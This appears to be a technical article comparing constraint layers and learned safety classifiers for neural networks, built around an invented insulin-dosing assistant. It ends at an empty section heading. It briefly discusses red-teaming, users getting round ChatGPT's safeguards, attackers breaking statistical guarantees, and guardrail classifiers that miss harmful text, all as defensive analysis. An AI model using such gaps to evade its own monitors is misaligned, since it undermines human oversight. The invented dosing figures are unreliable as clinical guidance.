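# Hard output constraints and learned safety classifiers for neural networks compared

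## What it means to guarantee a property of a network's output

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, sensor readings or a question, into an output, such as a label, a control signal or a paragraph of text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Because no programmer writes the rule that connects input to output, programmers cannot read through it to check that a dangerous output will never occur.

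Engineers have two main ways to keep a network's outputs within bounds when a bad output can injure someone. A constraint layer is a fixed computation after the network that maps or restricts every output to an exactly defined set. A learned safety classifier is a second model, trained on labelled examples to score how likely an output is to be unsafe, and the system blocks any output that scores above a threshold. People use the word "guarantee" for both methods, but the claims they make with it differ greatly in strength.

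### Properties and a running example

A neural network is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output y = f(x). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each step is simple, but Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that it can still be very hard to establish whether the whole network has a given input-output property. A language model is also a function, but it maps each prompt to a probability distribution over possible texts. The system usually draws one of these texts at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs.

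An output property is a yes-or-no condition on a network's input x and output y together. One common notation, used in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), is a function g(x, y) that is zero or positive when the output is acceptable and negative when it is not. For language models, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) assumes a test h(x, y) that equals 1 when a response is harmful for its prompt and 0 when it is safe. In practice, g is usually a formula that a computer can evaluate, whereas h stands for a judgement that somebody still has to supply. The paper's experiments replace h with a keyword-based rule, so the harm rates it reports are rates of keyword matches.

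The example here is an insulin-dosing assistant. The assistant and its numbers are invented and are no guide to clinical practice. Its input is a patient's record, which contains recent glucose readings, the carbohydrate content of the next meal, the insulin taken so far today and the daily limit a doctor has set. It outputs two dose numbers (mealtime and long-acting, in units of insulin), a machine-readable order for the clinic's dispensing software, and a few sentences of plain-language advice to the patient.

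Suppose the daily limit is 40 units and the patient has already taken 22, which leaves an allowance of 18. A sensible property is that neither dose is negative and the two add up to no more than 18. The feasible set, meaning all outputs that meet the property for this input, is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (18, 0) and (0, 18). An output of 8 and 14 units lies outside the triangle because it exceeds the allowance by 4 units. The same pair would pass for a patient with 25 units left, so the test needs the input as well as the output.

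### Four places to pursue a property

Developers can encourage the property during training by adding a penalty for violations to the loss, the number that training minimises. After training, they can try to prove that the network meets the property for every input in some region. Or they can leave the network unchanged and add a constraint layer or a classifier that acts on each output while the system runs.

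A proof and a constraint layer can both support the claim that a network's output has a given property. Min and Azizan (2024) note in *HardNet* that most verification methods check a network after training, whereas their layer enforces the constraints by construction and is already active during training. If a check fails, the developer still has to repair the network. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, verification also scales badly and often cannot handle semantic properties, which typically have no analytical form. A classifier can at least attempt to check semantic properties, but the true answer is not available while the system is running, a problem the same report raises for run-time monitoring in general.

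The training penalty takes the least work of the four and is the easiest to mistake for a guarantee. In the dosing example, it might be the square of the excess over the allowance, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose the training records pull the total dose t towards 22 units for a patient with 18 left. Training then minimises (t − 22)² + λ(t − 18)², and the minimum lies at t = (22 + 18λ)/(1 + λ). The total is 20 units with λ = 1, about 18.36 with λ = 10, and about 18.04 with λ = 100. Raising λ reduces the violation but worsens the fit to the data, and no finite λ brings the total down to 18.

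That calculation assumes perfect optimisation and a patient included in the training data. In practice, optimisation is imperfect and the data do not include every patient. *DiffSlack* (2026) lists the penalty weights, the quality of the optimisation and the coverage of the training data as the factors that determine a penalty's effect. The penalty is also computed only during training, so nothing in the running system reacts when a new input produces a violation. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (November 2026) gives the lack of any general guarantee at run time as the reason for building constraints into the network.

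Min and Azizan compared plain networks, networks trained with a penalty for violations, and networks with their constraint layer. In one experiment, they trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 to imitate a function whose values had to stay out of certain regions, then tested them at 401 points between −2 and 2. The largest violation averaged 3.16 for the plain network, 3.70 with the penalty, and 0.00 with the constraint layer. In a second experiment, steering a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, the penalty cut the largest violation from 157.62 to 6.92. The layer again brought it to 0.00, though its routes had a higher cost measure than those of the penalty-trained network (518.85 against 480.10). These are small problems chosen by the layer's designers, but the penalty's failure to eliminate violations is what the argument above predicts.

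Similarly, Dutt and his co-authors describe much of today's alignment training for language models as a reweighting of probabilities, after which outputs that were possible before training often remain possible but less likely. Making an output less likely is useful, but it does not rule that output out.

### Three claims under one word

Even in careful documents, "guaranteed" can have more than one meaning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it both for systems that are certain to meet their specification and for systems that meet it with a probability that can be guaranteed. The word could easily be extended to a system that nobody has managed to break yet. The simplest way to tell these claims apart is to ask what would refute each one.

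A *worst-case guarantee* states that f(x) meets a property for every input x in a stated domain. For the dosing assistant, it might state that for every record with an allowance between 0 and 40 units, neither dose is negative and their sum does not exceed the allowance. A single counterexample in the domain refutes the guarantee, however rare or contrived the input. A corrupted record with an allowance of −5 does not refute it, because that record lies outside the domain. A patient who takes a permitted dose, skips the meal and collapses does not refute it either, because the guarantee covers the doses and not their effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes properties that relate inputs to outputs from properties that relate inputs to outcomes. A claim about outcomes requires a model of the world as well as of the network.

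A *statistical guarantee* bounds how often violations occur. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives the standard form, in which the risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Here α is the violation rate the user will accept, and δ is the chance that the system was calibrated on misleading data, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls "a bad calibration set". With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, a developer who follows the procedure has at most a 5% chance of producing a system whose true violation rate exceeds 1%.

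A single violation therefore doesn't refute the guarantee, since a bound of 1% allows one in every hundred outputs. A large fresh sample from the same distribution with a violation rate clearly above α would be evidence against it. Even that could result from the unlucky calibration that δ allows for, so refuting the method itself would require repeating the calibration many times and finding that it fails more often than promised. More often, the guarantee stops applying because later data no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so that data from earlier driving no longer represent current conditions. An attacker who picks inputs to cause violations breaks the same assumption deliberately.

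Statistical bounds also differ in what they measure. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying language-model output, calculates risk from the ratings of a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts text into risk levels. A harmful text that the guardrail model rates as safe adds nothing to that risk, so the certificate can hold even when some output is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt, which reveals little about other prompts. Its method is especially good at finding lower bounds, numbers that the true probability of harm exceeds with high confidence. A lower bound above the promised α would be strong evidence against a statistical guarantee for that prompt.

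A *clean test record* is a statement that testers found no violation in a given number of attempts. Much of the evidence from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a safeguard, takes this form. The record is false only if it contains a mistake, such as a successful attempt that the testers graded as a failure. It guarantees little because it remains true even if a violation occurs the next day. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming shows "only the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible". Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release and that users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

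A test record with no violations gives a statistical guarantee only if the attempts are independent draws from the distribution the system will meet in use and every grade is correct. Under those conditions, zero violations in 300 attempts put the violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence. (For n attempts and confidence 1 − δ, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), a special case of the standard Clopper–Pearson interval for proportions.) Red-teamers try the attacks they can think of instead of drawing them at random. This makes them better than chance at finding faults, but it means the 1% bound doesn't apply, because their attempts are not a random sample from any distribution.

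Dalrymple and colleagues rate such evidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1 and automated red-teaming at levels 4 and 5. A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that the probability is zero, reaches level 9, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They regard only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. The scale therefore places worst-case guarantees close to rigorous bounds on a failure rate, and well above a clean test record.

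### Misses, false blocks, soundness and tolerance

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A miss is an output that violates the property and still gets through, such as a dose of 22 units that reaches the patient when the allowance is 18. A false block is an acceptable output that the safeguard stops or needlessly alters, such as a harmless reminder to eat breakfast that never reaches the patient.

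Reports give these errors as rates, and what a rate means depends on its denominator. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that filter users' requests, defines the missed-attack rate as the share of malicious requests that pass and the benign pass rate as the share of harmless requests that pass. Neither rate is a share of all traffic. If one message in a thousand is dangerous and a classifier misses 5% of the dangerous ones, it misses one message in 20,000 overall. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, false blocks outnumber misses by about 200 to one.

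A check is sound if everything it accepts must logically meet the stated property, and complete if it never raises a false alarm. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of verification methods, explains soundness and completeness by analogy with the two kinds of error in statistical hypothesis testing. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that rejects everything is sound. Useful methods often give up some completeness for speed. Liu and colleagues describe verifiers that compute a region somewhat larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. These verifiers are sound but can raise false alarms. If the true total dose never exceeds 17 units but the verifier's estimate reaches 19, it will report a possible violation of the 18-unit allowance where none exists.

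A sound check guarantees only the property as it was written. If a doctor lowered a patient's dose limit last week and the record still shows the old limit, a sound check will accept a dose above the new limit as long as it is within the old one.

Tolerance is the amount of violation that a numerical method accepts when it counts a constraint as satisfied. Many constraint layers approach the feasible set through repeated small corrections, so some violation may remain after any finite number of them. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, its procedure enforces nonlinear constraints "to arbitrary tolerance", so the remaining violation can be as small as the user likes but need not be zero. For insulin, a tolerance of 0.001 units is harmless, and an engineer who wants the limit to hold strictly can give the layer a limit of 17.999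 instead of 18. The syntax of a machine-readable order allows no such margin, because one missing bracket makes the order invalid.

### What each output of the dosing assistant invites

The property required of the two dose numbers is already expressed as a few inequalities, so a constraint layer is a natural choice. The layer might use projection, which replaces an output outside the feasible set with a nearby point inside it (in the strict sense of the term, the nearest point).

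The order is text in a fixed format, with certain fields, a certain syntax, and a number where the dispensing software expects one. It suits constrained decoding, a constraint layer for text that forbids, at each step of generation, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a commercial version from 2024 that combined this kind of restriction with extra training on complicated formats. In the company's own tests, the new model matched the required format every time, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. The model, the training and the restriction all changed at once, so the comparison does not isolate the restriction's effect. The perfect score also covers only the outputs tested, so a worst-case claim about the format would have to rest on how the restriction works.

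The advice to the patient has no such form, because whether a sentence about skipping a meal is safe depends on the patient, the doses and how a worried person will read it, and nobody has a formula for that. A learned safety classifier with a threshold suits this case, along with a fallback for when the classifier blocks a message, such as showing a standard leaflet with the clinic's telephone number.

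## Stating the required property exactly

Doctors, lawyers and regulators write safety requirements as sentences, and someone then has to turn each sentence into a test that a computer can run. This is easy for some sentences and barely possible for others. *Science of Safe AI* collects definitions of safety that range from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen".

Such a test usually has two parts, a precondition P that defines which inputs the claim covers and a postcondition Q that states the output property. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y). For every input x that meets P, the input and the output y together must meet Q.

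### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a patient has taken 34 units of insulin today and her daily limit is 40. Her next order can then total at most 6 units. Let m be the mealtime dose, b the long-acting dose, L the daily limit and u the insulin taken today. The order must satisfy m ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and m + b ≤ L − u.

In this formula, "so far today" could mean since midnight or within the last 24 hours. If the count restarts at midnight, a patient could receive 40 units at 11 pm and 40 more at 1 am without breaking the rule. Counting over the last 24 hours prevents this.

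Familiar words are often too vague to state a requirement exactly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of "flight". Airline staff use the word all day, yet it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the two legs of one flight. Jackson advises engineers to start from things people can reliably recognise, such as a plane, a take-off and a landing, and to define everything else in terms of them.

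He also separates a requirement, R, which is a condition on the world, from a specification, S, which is a condition on the signals that pass between the machine and the world. R must follow logically from S together with assumptions about the world, E. In the example, R is that no more than 40 units enter the patient's body in 24 hours. S is the formula above, applied to the numbers in her record. E is the assumption that the record lists every injection and that she takes exactly what the clinic dispenses. If she injects 5 units from a pen at home and tells nobody, an order can satisfy S even though R is violated. Much of the dispute over proof-based AI safety is about whether anyone can write down an adequate E for a system that acts in the open world.

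### Four checks on a candidate test

An engineer should first check that the system has the information the test needs. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson allows a specification to mention only what the machine shares with its surroundings, and to constrain only what the machine controls. His 1997 paper gives an example that breaks this rule, in which a customer might want a lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. The condition is easy to write as a formula, but no controller can satisfy it with ordinary lift equipment, because buttons and floor sensors do not identify passengers. The dose test passes this check because all four numbers are in the record or the output.

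Other requirements cannot be checked from a single output because they compare one run of the network with another. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan system in which a higher income, all else being equal, should never turn an approval into a refusal. A similar requirement for dosing might be that a larger meal never leads to a smaller mealtime dose. The system could run the network again with a slightly larger meal and compare the doses, but that doubles the computation and covers only one pair of inputs. Guaranteeing this for every pair takes a proof about the network itself.

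The test also has to finish in time. The dose formula needs only two small sums and three comparisons. A test that simulated the patient's glucose for 1,000 combinations of meal size and timing, at 5 milliseconds each, would take 5 seconds. That is fast enough before a meal, but running the test after every word of a 200-word message would take more than 16 minutes.

There may not be an acceptable output for every input that P covers. With an allowance of 6 units, two doses of zero pass. But if a nurse has given an extra dose and the record shows 43 units against a limit of 40, the allowance is −3 and no pair of non-negative doses passes. Separate rules can also conflict. Suppose a second rule requires at least 1 unit of mealtime insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. A meal with 80 grams then needs at least 8 units, but the allowance is only 6.

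In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors, which are programs that follow another program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He notes that several monitors together enforce all their rules, but in the 80-gram case no order satisfies both rules. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove that monitors can enforce every computable rule of the form "nothing bad ever happens" except the one that counts everything as a violation. A constraint layer likewise has no valid output to return when an input leaves the feasible set empty. The specification therefore has to exclude such inputs from P and name a fallback for them, which here would probably be a call to the doctor.

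Finally, the engineer should ask whether passing the test prevents the harm or is only correlated with the harm's absence. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. As Jackson explains, the indicator showed whether current was on in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not the valve's position. The dose limit also has a gap, because two doses of zero pass but are dangerous for a patient who needs insulin. The limit prevents one kind of overdose, and the clinic needs another rule for underdosing.

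The requirement that the advice "does not discourage a patient from seeking urgent care" has an acceptable output, the standard leaflet, but it fails the other checks. The system has the text and the patient's record, but not the symptoms she left out or any sign that she was about to call an ambulance. A nurse could judge each message, but would take minutes to do it. There is also no reliable way to recognise discouragement. "You can wait until morning unless you start vomiting" will keep some patients at home and send others to hospital. "Shakiness usually passes once you have eaten" is true of many patients but could be disastrous for another. A cheerful message about breakfast could discourage someone who has just mentioned chest pain, even though it contains no discouraging words.

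### What a system can check while it is still writing

A language model produces text one token at a time, so it matters how early a violation becomes certain. In *BEAVER*, Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) call a constraint prefix-closed if every beginning of an acceptable text is itself acceptable. This means that once a text has broken the constraint, no continuation can repair it. In their example, a model writes commands for a computer under a rule against deleting files, changing permissions or touching a sensitive system file. Once the model has written "rm", the command for deleting files, it has broken the rule, so the system can stop there. The dosing assistant's requirement that "the advice never names a drug other than insulin" is also prefix-closed.

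A date format is not prefix-closed. "2024-10-15" is a valid date but its beginning, "2024", is not, so a check that demanded a valid date at every step would reject every date before the model could finish it. Suresh and colleagues instead check whether the text so far can still grow into a valid date, which makes the constraint prefix-closed. The same method works for arithmetic. If an order lists doses in whole units, with the mealtime dose first, and the total allowance is 6, then after a mealtime dose of 4 the system can forbid every long-acting dose except 0, 1 and 2.

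*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses "safety property" in a narrow technical sense, for a property that forbids some irreversible "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, so any unfinished run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper proves that every property of a program's runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The advice contains the clinic's telephone number" resembles a liveness property, because a message without the number could still supply it in the next line, however long the message already is.

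Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. It has to act on what has already happened, and the program might never do the good thing that a liveness property requires. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor that can also hold back actions and insert its own can enforce some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness. In the dosing assistant, such a monitor would hold the message until the model had finished and add the telephone number if it was missing. The patient would see nothing until the check was complete.

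Some properties can't be checked even once the message is complete. Nobody knows until hours later whether the patient's glucose falls dangerously at 3 am, or whether she stays at home with chest pain. Developers can use such outcomes to correct the assumptions in E or as labelled examples for a classifier, but not to block the message that caused them, because it has already been sent.

### Why "harmful text" has no exact definition

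Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. They propose specifying the larger system instead. For example, engineers can require that an emergency braking system keep a moving car more than a fixed distance from every obstacle, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Distance is a physical quantity, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the image.

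Harm from text has no comparable measure because it depends on the reader. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Likewise, a list of lethal insulin doses is reference material for a toxicologist but a danger to a suicidal reader. A test that examines only the text must give the same result for both readers. Even a perfect definition of harm would not guarantee a workable filter, since cryptographic results show that there are limits to what filters can detect.

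For images, researchers have partly avoided the problem of definition. They take a picture with a known label and require the network not to assign a wrong label to any picture within a small numerical distance β of it. If β is small enough, a person cannot see the difference, so the original label must still be right.

This substitution fails for words. Deleting "not" from "Do not delay calling an ambulance" reverses the advice, while "Ring for emergency help straight away" means the same as the original but shares no words with it. A neighbourhood made of one-word changes would therefore include the dangerous sentence and leave out the harmless one. Token numbers do not help, because they are positions in a vocabulary list and adjacent entries can be unrelated. Kezins and colleagues describe a tractable neighbourhood of texts with similar meanings as an open problem. Even for images, these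 neighbourhoods cover only part of what matters. *Science of Safe AI* notes that real disturbances come from sources such as rain and fog, and Seshia and colleagues add that some misclassifications matter much more than others.

Kezins and colleagues tried defining harm by example. They passed 9,900 toxic texts through a classifier, recorded its internal numbers just before the final decision, and fitted a box around those points. The box is an exact definition, since a text either falls inside it or does not. For a classifier built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. Using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. A looser statistical shape reached 97%, but shapes of that type generally include more harmless texts. Kinds of harm missing from the examples, such as encouragement of self-harm, fall outside the definition.

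Yet the same classifier did well at ordinary sorting. In a test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, it flagged all the harmful ones and three of the harmless ones. The test was small and covered only toxicity, but it suggests that a learned model can apply a distinction its developers cannot write down.

### A wrong specification, perfectly enforced

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, help an A320 slow down after touchdown. Both are dangerous at the wrong moment in flight, so the aircraft's automatic systems allowed them to deploy only when it was "on ground", and the designers had to define that condition as a test.

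According to the official accident report, as transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.

The crew came in fast because of reported wind shear, and the aircraft was banking to the right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those nine seconds the aircraft was rolling along the runway, but the test returned "not on ground". The spoilers and reversers then worked, but only 1,275 metres remained. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and a crew member and a passenger died.

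The investigators found that the aircraft was serviceable and that the crew had no way to override the lock-out. They also faulted the crew for landing too fast, overlooking an excessive tailwind and failing to abandon the landing, so the specification was only part of the cause. The lock-out worked exactly as its designers had specified. "Both shock absorbers compressed" is a stricter condition than "on the ground", so it protects strongly against reverse thrust in the air but withholds the reversers in some landings that need them. This was a false block, and on a short wet runway a false block of the brakes can be as deadly as a miss.

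### What a stricter stand-in costs

When nobody can state a property exactly, or the system lacks the information to test it, engineers can sometimes enforce a stricter property instead. Schneider explains that this works if every output that meets the stricter property also meets the original. The stricter property may also forbid acceptable outputs, and in the extreme case it forbids all of them. He discusses the rule that no user should wait forever for a resource. No monitor can detect a violation, because the wait could always end a moment later. A maximum waiting time is enforceable, but it also forbids waits that would have ended shortly after the limit.

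Banning a list of phrases, such as "no need to see a doctor", does not guarantee the required property, because the ban can miss harmful outputs as well as block harmless ones. For example, "You'll be fine by morning" passes the ban and could still keep a patient at home.

Let p be the share of outputs that meet the original property and q the share that pass a true stand-in. Every output that passes the stand-in also meets the original property, so the stand-in wrongly blocks a fraction (p − q)/p, or 1 − q/p, of the outputs that meet the original property.

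Suppose the clinic allows only sentences that its clinicians have approved for the patient's situation. Of 1,000 draft messages, 990 are acceptable and 700 contain only approved sentences. This rule blocks the 10 bad messages and 290 acceptable ones. Its false-block rate is 290/990, about 29%, and about 97% of the messages it blocks are acceptable. The rule can be relied on to catch every bad message only if the clinicians have approved no bad sentences.

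The clinic does not know p, because it has no exact test for the original property. But p cannot exceed 1, so the false-block rate cannot exceed 1 − q. The clinic can therefore calculate this upper limit (30% in this case) from its logs without judging any messages.

For numerical outputs, the false-block rate depends on where the network's outputs fall, so it can differ greatly from the share of the feasible set that a safe stand-in removes. Suppose patients may inject up to 2 units at home that are not yet recorded. A patient with a recorded allowance of 6 units then has a true allowance between 4 and 6, and the safe stand-in limits the total to 4. If she injected nothing at home, her feasible set shrinks from a triangle of area 18 to one of area 8, a loss of 56%. If 5% of the acceptable orders for such patients exceed 4 units, the false-block rate is 5%. If doctors usually prescribe close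 to the limit and 80% of orders exceed 4 units, the rate is 80%, and many patients get too little insulin. A reliable record of home injections would remove the need for the margin.

### Sorting requirements

The checks combine into a short procedure:

1. Write the requirement as a condition on the input and output. For each term, write down how the system will recognise it. If competent people would often disagree about a term, go to step 4.
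2. Remove everything the system cannot observe before it releases the output. If the condition no longer works, or takes too long to compute, go to step 4.
3. Find an acceptable output for every permitted input, and name a fallback for the rest. Then look for an output that passes and still causes the harm. If one exists, revise the condition or write down the assumption that excludes it. A condition that survives is *exactly statable*.
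4. Look for a stricter condition that passes steps 1 to 3. Try to find an output that passes it and breaks the original requirement. If there is none, measure the share of logged outputs it would block. If users can live with that share, the requirement is *partly statable, through a stand-in*.
5. Otherwise the requirement is *not statable*, and a learned classifier or a human reviewer has to judge it.

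| Requirement | Candidate test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total dose at most 6 units | m ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, m + b ≤ L − u, over 24 hours | Exactly statable, if the record is accurate |
| The order follows the dispensing format | The text so far can still become a valid order | Exactly statable |
| Every request eventually gets a reply | A reply within 30 seconds | Stand-in |
| No overdose, counting unrecorded home injections | Total at most the allowance minus 2 units | Stand-in |
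| Advice does not discourage urgent care | Approved sentences only | Stand-in if the clinic accepts up to 30% false blocks; otherwise not statable |

A requirement that cannot be stated exactly as a whole may still have a part that can. For example, when the latest glucose reading is below a level set by the doctor, the clinic could require every message to open with a fixed instruction to call for emergency help. The system can test that rule exactly and enforce it from the first token, leaving the classifier to judge the rest of the message.

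## Building a constraint layer for numerical outputs

The limit on a patient's total dose can be stated exactly, so a constraint layer can enforce it. Such a layer usually projects the network's output to the nearest acceptable output, which takes one line of arithmetic for a single linear limit. A real order must obey several limits at once, and the available layers differ in whether they then enforce those limits exactly, approximately, or only sometimes.

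### One limit

Write the network's raw output as a vector y and the limit as aᵀy ≤ c, where a holds a weight for each output and c is the bound. For a patient with 6 units left, y = (m, b) is the mealtime and long-acting dose, a = (1, 1) and c = 6. The points where aᵀy equals c form a straight line. The shortest way to a line runs at right angles to it, which here is the direction of a. The layer therefore moves from y to y − ta and picks the t that lands on the line:

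aᵀ(y − ta) = c, so t = (aᵀy − c) / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a, which is 2. An output that already meets the limit should not move, so the full formula is

P(y) = y − a · max(0, aᵀy − c) / ‖a‖²

If the network proposes (5, 4), the total exceeds the allowance by 3. Then t = 1.5, and the layer returns (3.5, 2.5).

"Nearest" here is measured in units of insulin, and a unit of either kind counts the same. The definition of projection in *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) allows a weight for each output, and choosing those weights is a clinical decision. If a change to the long-acting dose counted four times as much, the layer would take 2.4 units from the mealtime dose and 0.6 from the long-acting dose, and return (2.6, 3.4).

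A raw output of (8, 1) also totals 9, and the formula turns it into (6.5, −0.5). The total is now 6, but the order contains a negative dose because the formula does not require doses to be non-negative.

### Several limits at once

HardNet-Aff, the version of HardNet for linear limits, handles several of them without any repeated steps. Min and Azizan stack the limits into a matrix A with one row per limit and require lo ≤ Ay ≤ hi. The matrix and the bounds may change with the input, and an infinite bound stands for a missing one. The layer computes

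P(y) = y + A⁺ [max(0, lo − Ay) − max(0, Ay − hi)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The bracketed term is how far each row is out of bounds, and A⁺ converts those amounts into a change in y. Multiplying both sides by A turns A⁺ into AA⁺, which is the identity matrix, so each violated row moves exactly to its bound and every other row keeps its value.

The proof assumes that, for each input, some set of output values meets all the limits, and that A has full row rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. A therefore cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. Each row can carry both a lower and an upper bound, so two outputs allow at most four inequalities.

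If the two rows are the total (at most 6) and the long-acting dose (at least 0), the layer turns (8, 1) into (5, 1). It keeps the long-acting dose at 1 because that dose already meets its limit. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection. The result meets both limits, but the nearest order that does so is (6, 0). The mealtime dose has no row of its own, so the layer can make it negative, as when it turns a raw output of (1, 8) into (−2, 8).

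Adding the missing row gives three rows for two outputs. The total row is the sum of the other two, so the rank assumption fails and AAᵀ has no inverse. Many numerical libraries offer a generalised inverse that always exists, but with it the formula turns (8, 1) into (7, 0), which is still one unit over the limit. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same failure, where HardNet's projection lands outside the feasible set because the rows depend on one another. HardNet's guarantee therefore does not cover even a rule as simple as two non-negative doses with a capped total.

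### More limits than outputs

The nearest acceptable order to (8, 1) is a corner of the feasible triangle, where two limits hold with equality. CAffNet finds such points by trying every small group of limits. For each group, it projects the raw output onto the points where those limits hold with equality. It discards the candidates that break any other limit and keeps the nearest survivor. Zhao and her or his co-authors prove that at least one candidate survives whenever an acceptable output exists. For (8, 1), the candidates are:

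| Limits held with equality | Candidate | Acceptable? | Distance from (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total = 6 | (6.5, −0.5) | No | – |
| m = 0 | (0, 1) | Yes | 8.0 |
| b = 0 | (8, 0) | No | – |
| Total = 6 and m = 0 | (0, 6) | Yes | 9.4 |
| Total = 6 and b = 0 | (6, 0) | Yes | 2.2 |
| m = 0 and b = 0 | (0, 0) | Yes | 8.1 |

A second network, not shown in the table, can learn to slide candidates along the edges, so (5, 4) might become (2.5, 3.5) instead of (3.5, 2.5) if that suits the task better.

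The drawback is that n limits can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups. Eleven limits on five outputs give 1,023. A reduced version tries only single limits and the largest groups, which cuts the number to 473 in this example.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the enumeration by splitting the problem into two easy ones. In the dosing example, it adds a third number, T, for the total. The triples (m, b, T) with T = m + b form a plane, and those with m ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and T ≤ 6 form a box. Projecting onto the plane takes one formula, and projecting onto the box only requires clipping each number. The layer alternates between the two projections using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which also pulls the result towards the raw output so that it converges to the nearest acceptable point.

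Starting from (8, 1) with simple settings (σ = 0.5 and ω = 1 in the paper's notation), the algorithm's first four passes produce (8, 1), (7, 0), (6.67, −0.33) and (6.44, −0.22), and later passes approach (6, 0). After the third pass, each pass reduces the violation by a third. After 10 passes, the total is still 6.02 and the long-acting dose is −0.02. Every violation is below 0.001 units after 18 passes.

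### Staying inside the feasible set

Projection to the edge of the feasible set can hinder training. Raw orders of (5, 4), (6, 5) and (7, 6) all become (3.5, 2.5). Raising both raw doses equally doesn't change the final order, so the gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is zero in that direction. In HardNet the gradient vanishes completely if there are as many limits as outputs and the raw output violates all of them. Min and Azizan reply that other examples in the same batch usually allow training to continue. They also suggest training without the layer for a while before switching it on.

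Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, map every raw output strictly inside the feasible set instead. Their layer needs an anchor point in the interior, such as (2, 2). It draws a ray from the anchor through the raw output, finds where the ray leaves the set, and returns a point slightly short of there. The further the raw output is from the anchor, the closer the returned point is to the edge. The ray through (8, 1) leaves the triangle at (4.4, 1.6), and one of the paper's shortening formulas (with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1) gives about (4.37, 1.61). With this layer, different raw outputs always give different orders.

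The layer also changes outputs that were already acceptable. With the same settings, (3, 2) becomes (2.75, 2). A network trained with the layer can learn to compensate, but adding the layer after training would alter nearly every acceptable order, and each such change is a false block. Schneider and Kuhn therefore do not recommend it for correcting networks that are already trained.

In their portfolio test, a network spread money over 11 assets with at most 25% in each. The soft-radial layer reached a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.70, against 0.44 for nearest-point projection and 0.46 for an adapted HardNet. It took 0.76 milliseconds, compared with 5.81 for projection and 6.87 for HardNet. In a second test, on dispatching taxis, the soft-radial layer, HardNet and DC3 each served 84% of demand, while nearest-point projection served 72%. The speed advantage appeared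 in both tests, but the soft-radial layer improved on HardNet's quality only in the portfolio test.

### Always, or only in the limit

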